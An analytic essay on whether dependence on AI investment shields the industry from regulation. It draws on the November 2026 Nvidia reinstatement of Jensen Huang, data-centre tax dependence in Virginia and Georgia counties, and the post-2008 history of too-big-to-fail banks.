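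Companies and investors could put as much as $10.3 trillion into AI between 2025 and 2032, according to one estimate in Business Standard's *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go to*. But total spending overstates what AI adds to American growth, because gross domestic product (GDP) measures only what a country produces itself. Statisticians count the cost of a new data centre as investment, then subtract the imported equipment inside it. If a data centre costs $10 billion and $6 billion of that is imported chips and machinery, it adds $4 billion to GDP.

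Growth also depends on how much spending changes each year. If companies spend $400 billion on data centres this year and $400 billion next year, the builders keep their jobs, but the second year's spending adds nothing to growth. A rule that stopped spending from rising would therefore lower the growth figures, even if no project closed. A government that has boasted about those figures has an extra reason to avoid such a rule.

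Investors are paying for revenue they expect AI companies to earn in future. Anthropic listed its shares in November, although it had never made a profit, according to Senator Bernie Sanders. The shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offering price, but within days they were less than 6 per cent above it. Share prices based on expectations can change a lot in response to political news.

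### How a falling market can stop a rule

A rule that will cost a company money in two years lowers its share price as soon as investors expect the rule. In the week of the November 2026 midterm elections, the S&P 500's technology sector had its biggest one-day drop in more than six years. CNA attributed the fall to fears that Democratic victories would slow data-centre spending. Technology shares had already been sliding for a month, so the election cannot explain the whole decline, but the drop gave officials an estimate of what regulation would cost investors before anyone had drafted a bill. No market gives a similar estimate of the benefit of a good safety rule, which might be preventing an accident.

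President Trump has reacted to such signals before. In April 2025 he announced a pause on his higher tariffs after steep market losses, and traders now speak of a "Trump put", meaning that the administration will step in if the market falls far enough. The name comes from the put option, a contract that lets an investor sell at a guaranteed price. Tariffs hurt almost every kind of company, whereas an AI rule would hurt some much more than others. Bianco found that over the past year the AI half of the S&P 500 and the rest had a slight tendency to move in opposite directions. A moderate fall in AI shares might therefore do little damage to the rest of the market, although the two halves can still fall together in a panic, as they did in late November.

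### Nvidia in November 2026

The closest test so far began on 28 October, when The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The Justice Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had broken American export controls, and the company has denied wrongdoing. Jensen Huang, who had also had an affair with a subordinate, resigned on 12 November.

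Nvidia's shares were already falling when the scandal and the lack of a chief executive made the slide worse. They had peaked at $239.24 in October, when investors began to worry about the price of AI companies and how much the industry was borrowing. Hindustan Times reported that the shares lost 23 per cent in the week to 20 November, their worst week since 2008. The closing price on the 23rd implies that about two-thirds of the fall from the October peak happened before that week.

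On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7 per cent, and both it and the Dow Jones Industrial Average were then at least 10 per cent below their recent highs. Huang had offered to return, but the board had said it did not intend to reinstate him. Over the weekend Trump said publicly that he hoped the board would take him back. Vice President JD Vance, who once worked in Silicon Valley, helped make the case to directors, according to an unnamed source in Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. On Monday 23 November the board reinstated Huang, saying that "input from senior levels" of the government had satisfied it that he posed no national security risk.

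Nvidia's shares rose 31 per cent that day and the S&P 500 4.7 per cent. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reported that Trump told CNBC he had called into the board's meeting on Sunday night, but Times Leader reported that he declined to say whether he had. Nobody disputes that he pressed the directors. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he told CNBC.

### Why Trump stepped in

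When CNBC asked Trump whether the market had influenced him, he replied, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." He put it more strongly on 1 December, when he said that backing Huang had averted a market collapse (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*). Two days later he wrote in a post that he refused to be another Herbert Hoover, the president at the start of the Great Depression (reproduced in part in The Daily Beast's *Trump Takes Swipe at Long-Dead President in 390-Word Rant*).

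Trump also cited rivalry with China. The same post, as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Crashes Out Over Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Disastrous Hearing*, declared that "whoever wins the SI Race, WINS!" (Trump calls AI "super intelligence"). The Korea Times column *Chips too big to fail* (2026) suggests a different link with China, in which Nvidia's chips help to secure a steady supply of Chinese minerals. That is an inference from trade policy, and Trump did not give it as a reason.

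Trump also had personal reasons to want Huang back. The American Conservative's *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* describes frequent texts and calls between them since early 2025. Daly (2026), in *Nvidia Reinstates Huang After Trump Intervenes*, cites a CNBC report that Trump's Nvidia holding was worth between $12.5 million and $58 million, up from at most $1.3 million a year earlier. The Korea Times says the rally earned him up to $15 million. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reports Huang's testimony that he did not know of the holding and did not believe Trump expected anything in return. Nvidia had also given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. Trump had a conflict of interest, but this evidence doesn't establish that money decided the matter.

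The order of events is the best evidence that the market led Trump to push for Huang's return. Trump's friendship with Huang, his shares and the rivalry with China were all in place when Huang resigned, yet Trump praised him and suggested that Tim Cook, formerly of Apple, should take over. He pressed harder for Huang's return as prices fell. But in those same days Huang said publicly that he wanted to come back, and his allies told Trump that "deep staters" were working against him, according to unnamed sources in Curi and colleagues' report. Falling prices also cost Trump money. Market fear is probably the main explanation, but there was also lobbying, so the episode is an imperfect example of structural power working alone.

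The episode is also an odd example of a government losing leverage, because Trump made the board of Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, reverse a decision it had announced only days before. *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump*, by Boyle, Green and Trentmann, quotes John Coffee of Columbia Law School as saying, "We have a board that is not being run by its own directors." The administration used its power to protect the company's share price and chief executive, much as the Defense Department had tried to use its power over Anthropic to remove restrictions. Dependence on the market seems to have affected the government's goals more than its power over the company.

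Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had called for an outside chief executive and a "dramatic shakeup" at Nvidia, moderated his position on the Sunday before the reinstatement. Curi and colleagues reported that Huang's other opponents in the administration now risked a backlash from the president. Trump also cited his attorney general as confirming that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, although the Justice Department's investigation of Megaspeed was still open. A prosecutor who later found such evidence would have to contradict both Trump and the attorney general.

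### The investigations went on

Congress scrutinised Nvidia despite fear in the markets. Two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told him that neither his wealth nor "how indispensable you or others think you are" mattered, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any.

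Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) noted how willing Republican senators were to break with Trump. By the end of the hearing, Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 9 per cent since Huang's reinstatement, and Scott was still willing to subpoena its board. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounts. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* quoted an analyst who thought lawmakers had raised doubts about whether Huang's return would last.

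Voters tend to hold a president responsible for the whole economy, while a senator can attack one executive on television and share the blame for a falling market with 99 colleagues. Questioning Huang was also much easier than passing a law. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the hearing that Huang's lobbying had succeeded in getting restrictions on chip sales removed from the previous year's defence bill, and that she and others were trying to pass them again. If senators who denounced him vote for the restrictions while Nvidia's shares are falling, that will be much better evidence than the hearing that they can regulate the company despite investors' losses.

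The bailout did not settle investors' doubts about AI either. An analyst quoted in Hindustan Times pointed out that insurance against default by the industry's borrowers still cost more than it had before the midterms. If AI shares keep falling, the companies will have less economic weight to protect them, but officials may be most protective during the fall. A government might therefore find it easier to regulate after a crash than when one seems imminent.

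### Whether shareholders vote as shareholders

The broader claim is that AI companies gain political supporters as more people own their shares. But the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. On that split, a $1.2 trillion loss costs households in the top tenth an average of about $83,000 each and the others about $1,000 each, compared with an average of $9,200 across all households. By Olson's reasoning, only the top tenth has much reason to organise.

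Many of the others do not know what they own. The professionals running Los Angeles County's pension fund had to go through its holdings company by company to learn how much AI it contained, so a retired bus driver who draws a pension from it is unlikely to vote on the matter. She also has little reason to, because the fund owes her the same benefit whatever happens to Nvidia's share price. A crash would cost her money as a taxpayer, perhaps years later. Workers whose retirement accounts rise and fall with the market have more at stake, but Pew found that far fewer Americans are very concerned about the stock market than about AI's role in the economy.

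Owning shares can change political views. Before Israel's 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters shares to trade for several weeks, and those voters moved towards parties more favourable to peace negotiations. Financial self-interest alone did not explain the shift, because trading had also made them more aware of the economic risks of conflict. These voters were actively watching their investments, whereas an American with a pension can own AI shares for decades without looking at them. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that keen investors will form a constituency for the industry than that the public at large will.

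The midterms fit this reading. Democrats won Congress after a month of losses in technology shares, and many of their candidates campaigned against technology companies. The shareholders who did act during the Nvidia episode had a lot at stake. Staff, investors and Silicon Valley figures, including Elon Musk, signed an online petition for Huang's return. These people can reach a president directly, so they don't need to persuade millions of pension savers to vote with them.

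California and New York are among five states that together manage half of all public pension assets, and both have passed laws on frontier AI. Their legislators evidently did not think that protecting those pensions required them to leave developers alone. But the laws may have been too mild to threaten share prices, so they do not show what the same legislators would do about a rule that investors feared.

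### When the government owns shares

The Trump administration has already taken ownership stakes in private companies, including a large one in the chip maker Intel. The White House has described the Intel arrangement as a possible template for other companies. After the Nvidia rescue, Boyle and colleagues quoted Shelly Palmer, a consultant whose clients include Google, who thought the administration might want some advisory role there as well.

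A shareholder can vote for directors, see information earlier than the public and receive part of the profits. If AI makes a few companies extremely rich, public ownership would also spread some of the gains to people who own no shares. But it would give the state a reason to protect the share price. Suppose the government owns 10 per cent of a developer worth $1 trillion, and a new safety requirement would lower the company's value by 5 per cent. The government's stake would lose $5 billion in value on the day the rule is announced. If the treasury was already counting on that money, the official who proposed the rule would have to explain the loss.

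The state already has a milder version of this interest because it taxes company profits. Huang used it in his defence when he told senators that more sales around the world would mean more tax revenue for the American military. The American government went further in August 2025, when Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from selling H20 chips in China. Sales of $10 billion would bring the government $1.5 billion, on top of any tax. Export officials who proposed stopping the sales would be asking the government to give up that money.

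Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objects to government stakes in companies because investors may follow political backing rather than commercial prospects. A government stake could also strengthen a company against regulators, since private investors would assume that the government would not let its own holding collapse. Putting the shares in an independent fund with no say over regulation would reduce the conflict of interest between owning a company and regulating it, but ministers would still know what the fund owned.

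The government could instead ask for a veto without taking shares. Nippon Steel's takeover of US Steel in 2025 reportedly included a provision that lets Trump block major strategic decisions. A similar right over an AI developer, limited to matters such as moving a model's most sensitive files abroad, would give the government a say in those decisions without giving it dividends it could lose. Its value would still depend on who held it, because a president who feared a market collapse could use the veto to protect the company as easily as to restrain it.

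## Whether data centres make states and localities dependent

If companies gain power because officials depend on their investment, local government is a good place to look for evidence of it. A president may fear a market collapse, but a county board is more likely to worry about next year's school budget, and data centres pay for a large part of that budget in some places. The localities that host data centres are small, and a company can usually choose among several of them.

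### What states and counties offer

The largest incentive is often an exemption from sales tax. Without the exemption, a company that bought $1 billion of servers in a state with a 6 per cent sales tax would owe $60 million, and a similar sum each time it replaced them. Good Jobs First, a research group that wants to end these tax breaks, counted at least 36 states that exempt such purchases, according to beSpacific's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals*. Virginia generally requires at least 50 jobs and $150 million of investment in return, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025).

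Counties and cities rely on property tax, so they bargain over it. *Georgia County Official Says Data Center Will Cut Property Taxes* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to make negotiated payments instead of paying ordinary property tax on a 3.2-gigawatt data centre it plans to build in phases in Effingham County, Georgia. *Data Surge* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the mayor of Covington, also in Georgia, hopes a future Amazon site will let her city abolish its property tax for homeowners.

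Speed also attracts companies. In 2000 Loudoun County, Virginia, classed data centres as office parks, so companies could build them with little review. Companies also need a lot of electricity and a prompt connection to the grid. Neighbouring Prince William County's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022) concluded that a low tax on servers had probably helped the industry grow there, but that fibre-optic cable, affordable power and suitable land mattered as much or more.

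States have given up far more revenue through tax breaks for data centres than they expected. Texas first estimated that its exemption would cost $130 million a year, but the cost passed $1 billion in fiscal 2025, Bloomberg Government reported. Virginia's cost that year was $1.6 billion, about 16 times the early projections. Georgia raised its estimate for fiscal 2026 by 664 per cent, to $2.5 billion, according to Good Jobs First findings reported in AutoInformed. Nobody can calculate a reliable national total because 14 states do not disclose their losses, according to *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (Hardy, 2026).

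According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, found that data centres saved $928.6 million in sales tax in fiscal 2023 and estimated that each dollar the state gave up brought in about 48 cents of other state revenue. The net cost was therefore about $480 million. JLARC also found that five companies received 82 per cent of the benefit that year, according to The Commonwealth Institute. By Olson's reasoning, those five have ample reason to defend the exemption.

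The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) disputes the word "subsidy", since states almost always exempt the equipment that businesses use in production. That is a reasonable point about tax design, but it doesn't make the exemption easier to remove, because a legislature that now wants the revenue has to tax companies that have planned around not paying.

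### How often an incentive decides the location

An incentive benefits a state only if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute in Michigan, has studied how often that happens across industries. The institute estimated in 2018 that 75 to 98 per cent of companies receiving incentives would have made the same choice without them (cited in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). On that estimate, incentives change the company's choice in 2 to 25 per cent of cases. If a state gives $10 million to each of 100 projects, it spends $1 billion to win between 2 and 25 of them, or $40 million to $500 million for each project it would otherwise have lost.

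Researchers at the University of Georgia estimated that 70 per cent of the state's data-centre projects would probably have come anyway. The exemption would then account for the other 30 per cent, slightly above Bartik's range. The higher share is plausible because data centres spend unusually large sums on taxable equipment.

These estimates suggest that companies often bluff when they threaten to leave over a tax, but officials can't tell which ones are. A governor who wrongly assumes a company is bluffing loses the project in public, while the cost of conceding too much is spread across a budget that few voters read.

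### A dependent budget: Loudoun County

Loudoun, a suburb of Washington with more than 250 data centres, probably depends on the industry more than any other large American county. Its income from data centres grew from $150 million in 2015 to $1.1 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*. Data centres supplied 38 per cent of the county's general fund on less than 3 per cent of its land, according to a presentation by Rizer (2025), the county's economic development director, in *Workloads Watts Where They Land Data Center Shifts*. The Loudoun Coalition, a civic group, puts the share at 45 per cent in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), but it counts only local taxes.

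Over the same period the county cut its tax rate on real property (land and buildings), including homes, from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026. Data centres need no school places and few other services, so the county receives $26 in tax for every $1 it spends on them, according to a county estimate quoted in Bader's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*.

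Figures in Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* help estimate how a loss would affect homeowners. One cent on the real property rate raised about $17.3 million, so the county's taxable land and buildings were worth about $173 billion, including $41 billion of data centres. The average homeowner's bill was $6,280, which implies a home worth about $780,000. Each extra cent would cost that owner $78 a year.

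| Fall in data-centre revenue | Annual loss | Real property rate needed to replace it | Extra cost to the average homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $110 million | $0.87 | About $500 a year |
| 25% | $275 million | $0.96 | About $1,240 a year |
| 100% | $1.1 billion | $1.64 | About $6,500 a year |

The 10 and 25 per cent cases assume that the companies keep their buildings but own less valuable equipment. If the buildings disappeared too, each cent on the rate would raise only $13.2 million, so a total loss would more than double the rate. The trade group NetChoice's *How are Data Centers Updating Community Infrastructure* (2026) gives a similar figure of $5,800. Rizer has said that data centres save the average homeowner about $3,800, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative*. These figures all probably overstate the benefit, because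 without data centres some of the land would hold other businesses and the county would have spent less.

A sudden total loss of data-centre revenue is very unlikely, but a gradual decline is built into the tax. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) explains that servers lose taxable value as they age, so Loudoun has had to keep approving new buildings to maintain its revenue. The county started a reserve in 2023, which the 2026 budget proposal would have brought to about $128 million. That could replace a 10 per cent fall in revenue for a little over a year. One retired teacher told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year to stop the construction. If every homeowner and business paid at the same rate, the county could replace about 30 per cent of its data-centre revenue.

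### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a host government gains bargaining power after a company invests. Before a mining company digs, it can go elsewhere, so a government that wants the mine offers low taxes. Once the company has paid for a shaft it cannot move, the government can raise taxes, and the company will keep digging as long as the mine covers its running costs. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms become obsolete.

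Prince William County kept attracting data centre companies while it raised its tax on computer equipment. The rate used to be $1.25 per $100 of assessed value, when most other personal property was taxed at $3.70. It was $2.15 by 2023, and the county raised it to $3.70 in 2024, according to Prince William County (2025). Supervisors then moved to $4.15 for fiscal 2026, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). The annual tax on servers assessed at $1 million therefore rose from $12,500 to $41,500. The county expected $549.7 million from data centres in fiscal 2027, up from about $52 million in fiscal 2020, according to Potomac Local News' *Prince William bills to rise $203 under flat tax rate* (2026). Neighbouring Loudoun also charges $4.15, so companies could not get a lower rate by moving there.

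However, a company can leave a data centre more easily than a mine. The building and its power lines stay where they are, but the company replaces the servers every few years and can put the new ones in another state. In Prince William, the equipment brings in more tax than the buildings do. A company that plans to expand can also withhold new investment. During Virginia's budget dispute in 2026, Rizer defended the state's sales-tax exemption by reminding a technology council, "We gave our word that through 2035, the tax incentive would be in place." He said operators were rethinking their investments in the state, SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia* reported.

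A company can also write the early terms into a contract. Stafford County, south of Prince William, has agreed to keep qualifying Amazon buildings at the $1.25 equipment rate, with reimbursements, until 2051. Supervisors who reviewed the agreement in April 2026 worried that residents would get "almost zero upside", according to Potomac Local News' *Stafford Supervisors Review Data Center Revenue Forecast* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit can also protect existing terms. When Loudoun considered ending the right of some planned projects to proceed under old rules, its attorney warned that litigation could cost $60 million, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders table debate over data center approvals*.

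Virginia's Senate wanted to end the exemption from 2027, and the House of Delegates wanted to keep it. In June they compromised, keeping the exemption but adding a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, capped at $600 million a year, Virginia Business reported. The state will reach the cap when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant load of 6.2 gigawatts. Data centres in Loudoun County alone already use at least 3 gigawatts. After that, the state won't raise any more from this tax as the industry grows, but the exemption will keep costing it more.

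### Hosts begin to refuse

Loudoun's supervisors ended automatic approval for most new data centres in 2025. On 17 November 2026 they voted 7 to 1, with one abstention, to pause decisions on certain applications for up to 12 months, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*. They backdated the pause to 15 September. In September, county staff had recommended taking no action, and the industry's trade group warned of lawsuits. Juli Briskman, a supervisor who led the push, saw the county's reliance on data centres as a reason to restrict the industry. She called that reliance "so fiscally irresponsible", according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County to discuss possible data center moratorium*.

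Loudoun's pause is fairly mild. It could affect 33 applications, but staff can continue to review them, and it exempts an important business district and projects that need only administrative approval, according to Business News This Week's *Northern Virginia's Data Centre Boom Faces Power and Planning Challenges* (2026). The county still collects tax on its existing data centres. It has paused the growth of its dependence for a year, which is much easier than giving up revenue it already receives.

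Stafford is a harder test because it has less money. In November its planning commission voted 4 to 3 to recommend refusing a group of applications that the developer expected to bring in about $193 million a year (Potomac Local News, *Stafford Planning Commission recommends denial of 11 data center applications*, 2026). The county's forecast implies only about $320 million in property tax for fiscal 2027. Commissioners who voted for refusal cited the loss of forest and farmland. The elected supervisors still have to decide that case, but in early December they rejected a different project, their first refusal of a data centre (Eastland, *Stafford BOS Records First Data Center NO Vote, Denies Potomac Creek Applications*, 2026).

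By March 2026, more than a dozen states were also cutting back or rewriting their tax exemptions for data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). Minnesota repealed its exemption for the electricity data centres use, and Ohio's governor stopped granting new exemptions.

In the November elections, Democrats campaigned on data centres in states with many projects. Miller and colleagues reported that Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after campaigning on unease about data centres, although Elon Musk had spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in the state. Texas also followed a strong national swing, so the issue may not have decided the race, but it has changed what politicians expect. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, thought the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all" where her party most needed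 it.

### The federal permitting law

Congress responded within a month. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December. President Trump signed it two days later, as the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) records.

The act speeds up federal environmental reviews, shortens the time for challenging a project and limits who can sue. New data centres must have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. One sponsor's office cited an estimate that data centres could pay about $55 billion towards transmission lines over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the old policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).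 Critics doubt that companies will pay in full. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, by Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, points out that utilities need only obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that they can recover their costs, and that a data centre's legal owner may be a shell company with few assets.

The permitting act speeds up construction for the industry, and voters got a promise about their energy bills. Major AI companies made no public statements on the bill, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). They may not have needed to, since unions, clean-energy firms and fossil-fuel groups were all campaigning for it. The act also stops future administrations from revoking permits that earlier presidents authorised, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting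 energy projects*. This will make some of these projects harder for a later government to reverse.

### Whether any of this reaches the models

A county can refuse to rezone a farm or limit the noise from a generator, but it has no authority over what a company trains in a data centre. If Loudoun County rejects a project, the developer can train the same model elsewhere. Widespread refusals might slow frontier training by making computing power scarce, but they would also slow online shopping and hospital records, and they would not require any developer to test its models more carefully.

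Local dependence could affect rules on frontier AI through state legislatures, which vote on both tax exemptions and AI laws. A company might warn a governor that it will build its next data centre in another state if a strict law on models passes. That threat is less convincing than one over tax, because building elsewhere avoids the state's property and electricity taxes but not a law that covers any developer whose models people in the state use. The company would be giving up a good site only to punish the state. Many data centres also belong to cloud companies, which would lose less from such a law than frontier developers would, although some own stakes in those developers.

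Local governments' dependence on data centres strongly protects the industry's tax breaks and existing buildings, but it probably does little to protect the industry from rules on AI models. That could change as frontier developers build their own sites. OpenAI expects to complete its project in Effingham County, Georgia, in phases from 2028, and the state's legislators would then be writing rules for a company that helps pay for a county's services. But one county elects only a few of those legislators, so OpenAI would need sites in many more districts before local revenue gave it much influence over a state AI law.

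## What the too-big-to-fail banks show

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks had influence in many districts because they lent to households and businesses in all of them. The largest banks also had the advantage of being too big to fail, meaning that their collapse would do so much damage that people expected the government to rescue them. Their history is a useful precedent because it is longer than the AI industry's. The banks grew and took risks that went wrong. The government rescued them and then imposed much stricter rules, some of which it later removed.

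### Lobbying and risky loans

Between 2000 and 2007, American lenders made millions of mortgages to people with poor credit. They bundled many of these loans into bonds and sold them, a practice called securitisation, which passed much of the risk to investors.

*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) compared lenders' mortgage records with their lobbying. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage lending and securitisation made bigger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded their lending faster, and securitised a faster-growing share of their loans. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on payments in the areas where these lenders had expanded fastest. Lobbying lenders' shares did unusually badly when Lehman Brothers collapsed and unusually well when the government announced its bailout. These lenders were more likely to receive bailout money.

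Reckless lenders might also be more likely to hire lobbyists, so Igan and colleagues ran several checks in an earlier version of their paper. They tested whether lobbying on issues unrelated to mortgages also predicted risky loans, as it should if lobbying were only a sign of an aggressive company. They also used state laws to compare lenders before and after a change in the rules. The main finding held, which makes coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show whether lenders took risks because they expected a rescue or lobbied to keep a profitable business legal.

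Voters and lenders often both wanted easy mortgage lending. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi found in *The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* that from 2002 the mortgage industry increasingly gave money to representatives whose districts had many borrowers with poor credit. A representative who defended easy lending there could please both donors and constituents.

### The rescue and the vote

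Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The Treasury then asked Congress for $700 billion. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the rescue bill by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell by almost 9 per cent that day. Four days later the House passed a revised bill by 263 to 171. The revised bill added tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance, so falling share prices were probably not the only reason for the reversal.

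*The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2010) examines the votes on the bank rescue law and on another law from the same year, which helped homeowners at risk of losing their homes. Representatives were more likely to support the homeowners' law if mortgage defaults had risen sharply in their districts, especially in competitive districts. They responded to defaults on mortgages but not on other debts, and more to defaults among voters of their own party. Representatives who had received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the bank rescue.

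The study supports both sides of the argument about AI companies. Representatives noticed quite precisely when their own voters were in trouble, as people who expect growth to bring regulation would predict. But representatives who received more campaign money were also more likely to support the law that most directly benefited the donors. The donations may not fully explain those votes, because representatives from financial centres may have both attracted more donations and had more bank employees to protect.

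Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, told a commission in 2010 that a disorderly failure would have cost the economy far more than preventing one. The government recovered more from the banks than it had invested in them, so the lasting objection was mostly about fairness. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026) that the Obama administration suffered because people believed it had rescued bankers, held nobody accountable and left everyone else to cope.

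### Stricter rules after the crisis

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, less than two years after the rescue. The act required every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets to pass regular stress tests, in which supervisors estimate its losses in a severe recession. These companies also had to write plans for their own orderly bankruptcy. The act also created a consumer finance bureau and a procedure for winding up a large financial company that is failing.

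In 2015 the Federal Reserve added a capital surcharge for the eight largest and most connected American banks. Capital is the money a bank can lose before it is unable to repay its creditors. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a surcharge of 2.5 per cent means another $25 billion of capital. The surcharge rises with a bank's size and connections, so a bank can lower it by shrinking.

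AIG was an insurer, so Congress also wanted a way to supervise large financial companies that are not banks. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council could give a company a systemic-importance designation, which puts it under stricter supervision because its failure could harm the whole economy. It designated four companies.

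| Company | Designated | Released | How it got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, after AIG had sold large businesses |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after it had sold most of its lending business |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

### How the rules weakened

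The insurer MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation. The judge ruled that the council had assumed MetLife would get into trouble without assessing how likely that was, and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018. A court could similarly require a regulator trying to restrain an AI developer to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

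GE Capital's exit was arguably a success, because the company had become much less dangerous. The releases of AIG and Prudential are harder to judge, since both remained very large. But after October 2018, the council supervised no non-bank company through this power. It made designation easier again in 2023, but designated no company before the administration changed in 2025.

Congress eased the rules for mid-sized banks in May 2018 by raising the threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Senate passed the law by 67 votes to 31, with about a third of Democrats in favour. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015, arguing that banks like his posed no danger to the financial system.

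Silicon Valley Bank had grown to about $209 billion in assets by the end of 2022, and most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. Regulators then used an emergency exception to protect its uninsured depositors as well. In its review, the Federal Reserve calculated that in February 2023 the bank would have fallen about 17 per cent short of the old rules' requirement for easily sold assets. It also blamed the bank's managers, and supervisors for acting too slowly, so the 2018 law was only part of the cause.

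Even this failure did not restore the old threshold. In July 2023, regulators proposed tougher capital rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Banks campaigned against the proposal with television advertisements during football games, and regulators had not adopted it when the Biden administration left office. In November 2025, regulators instead approved a looser limit on the largest banks' borrowing, which took effect in April 2026.

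The largest banks still face stress tests and surcharges that did not exist in 2008, so the industry did not simply recapture its regulators. The companies that escaped stricter supervision were mostly mid-sized banks and insurers. Mid-sized banks had customers in many districts and were not widely blamed for the crisis, which made them easier for legislators of both parties to help. By Culpepper's reasoning, bank supervision had also become a quiet issue again by 2018, meaning that few voters were paying attention to it.

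### Too big to prosecute

In December 2012 HSBC admitted that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank, and agreed to pay about $1.9 billion. The Justice Department used a deferred prosecution agreement instead of seeking a conviction. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company keeps its promises.

Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in March 2013 that some institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". He said prosecutors received warnings that a criminal charge would harm the national or even the world economy. Two months later he told a House committee that he had been misunderstood and that "banks are not too big to jail".

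In 2016 Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published internal documents showing that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecuting HSBC. Holder and other leaders overruled it because they feared the financial consequences. British officials had also raised concerns on behalf of HSBC, which had refused the British government's capital in 2008. The documents make Holder's first statement more convincing than his second, at least in this case.

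Prosecutors did later convict large banks. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to crimes in 2014, and the parent or main banking companies of Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and RBS did so in 2015. None of them collapsed as a result, partly because American regulators agreed to let them keep operating. These cases removed much of the original excuse for not prosecuting, because they showed that a bank could be convicted without being closed.

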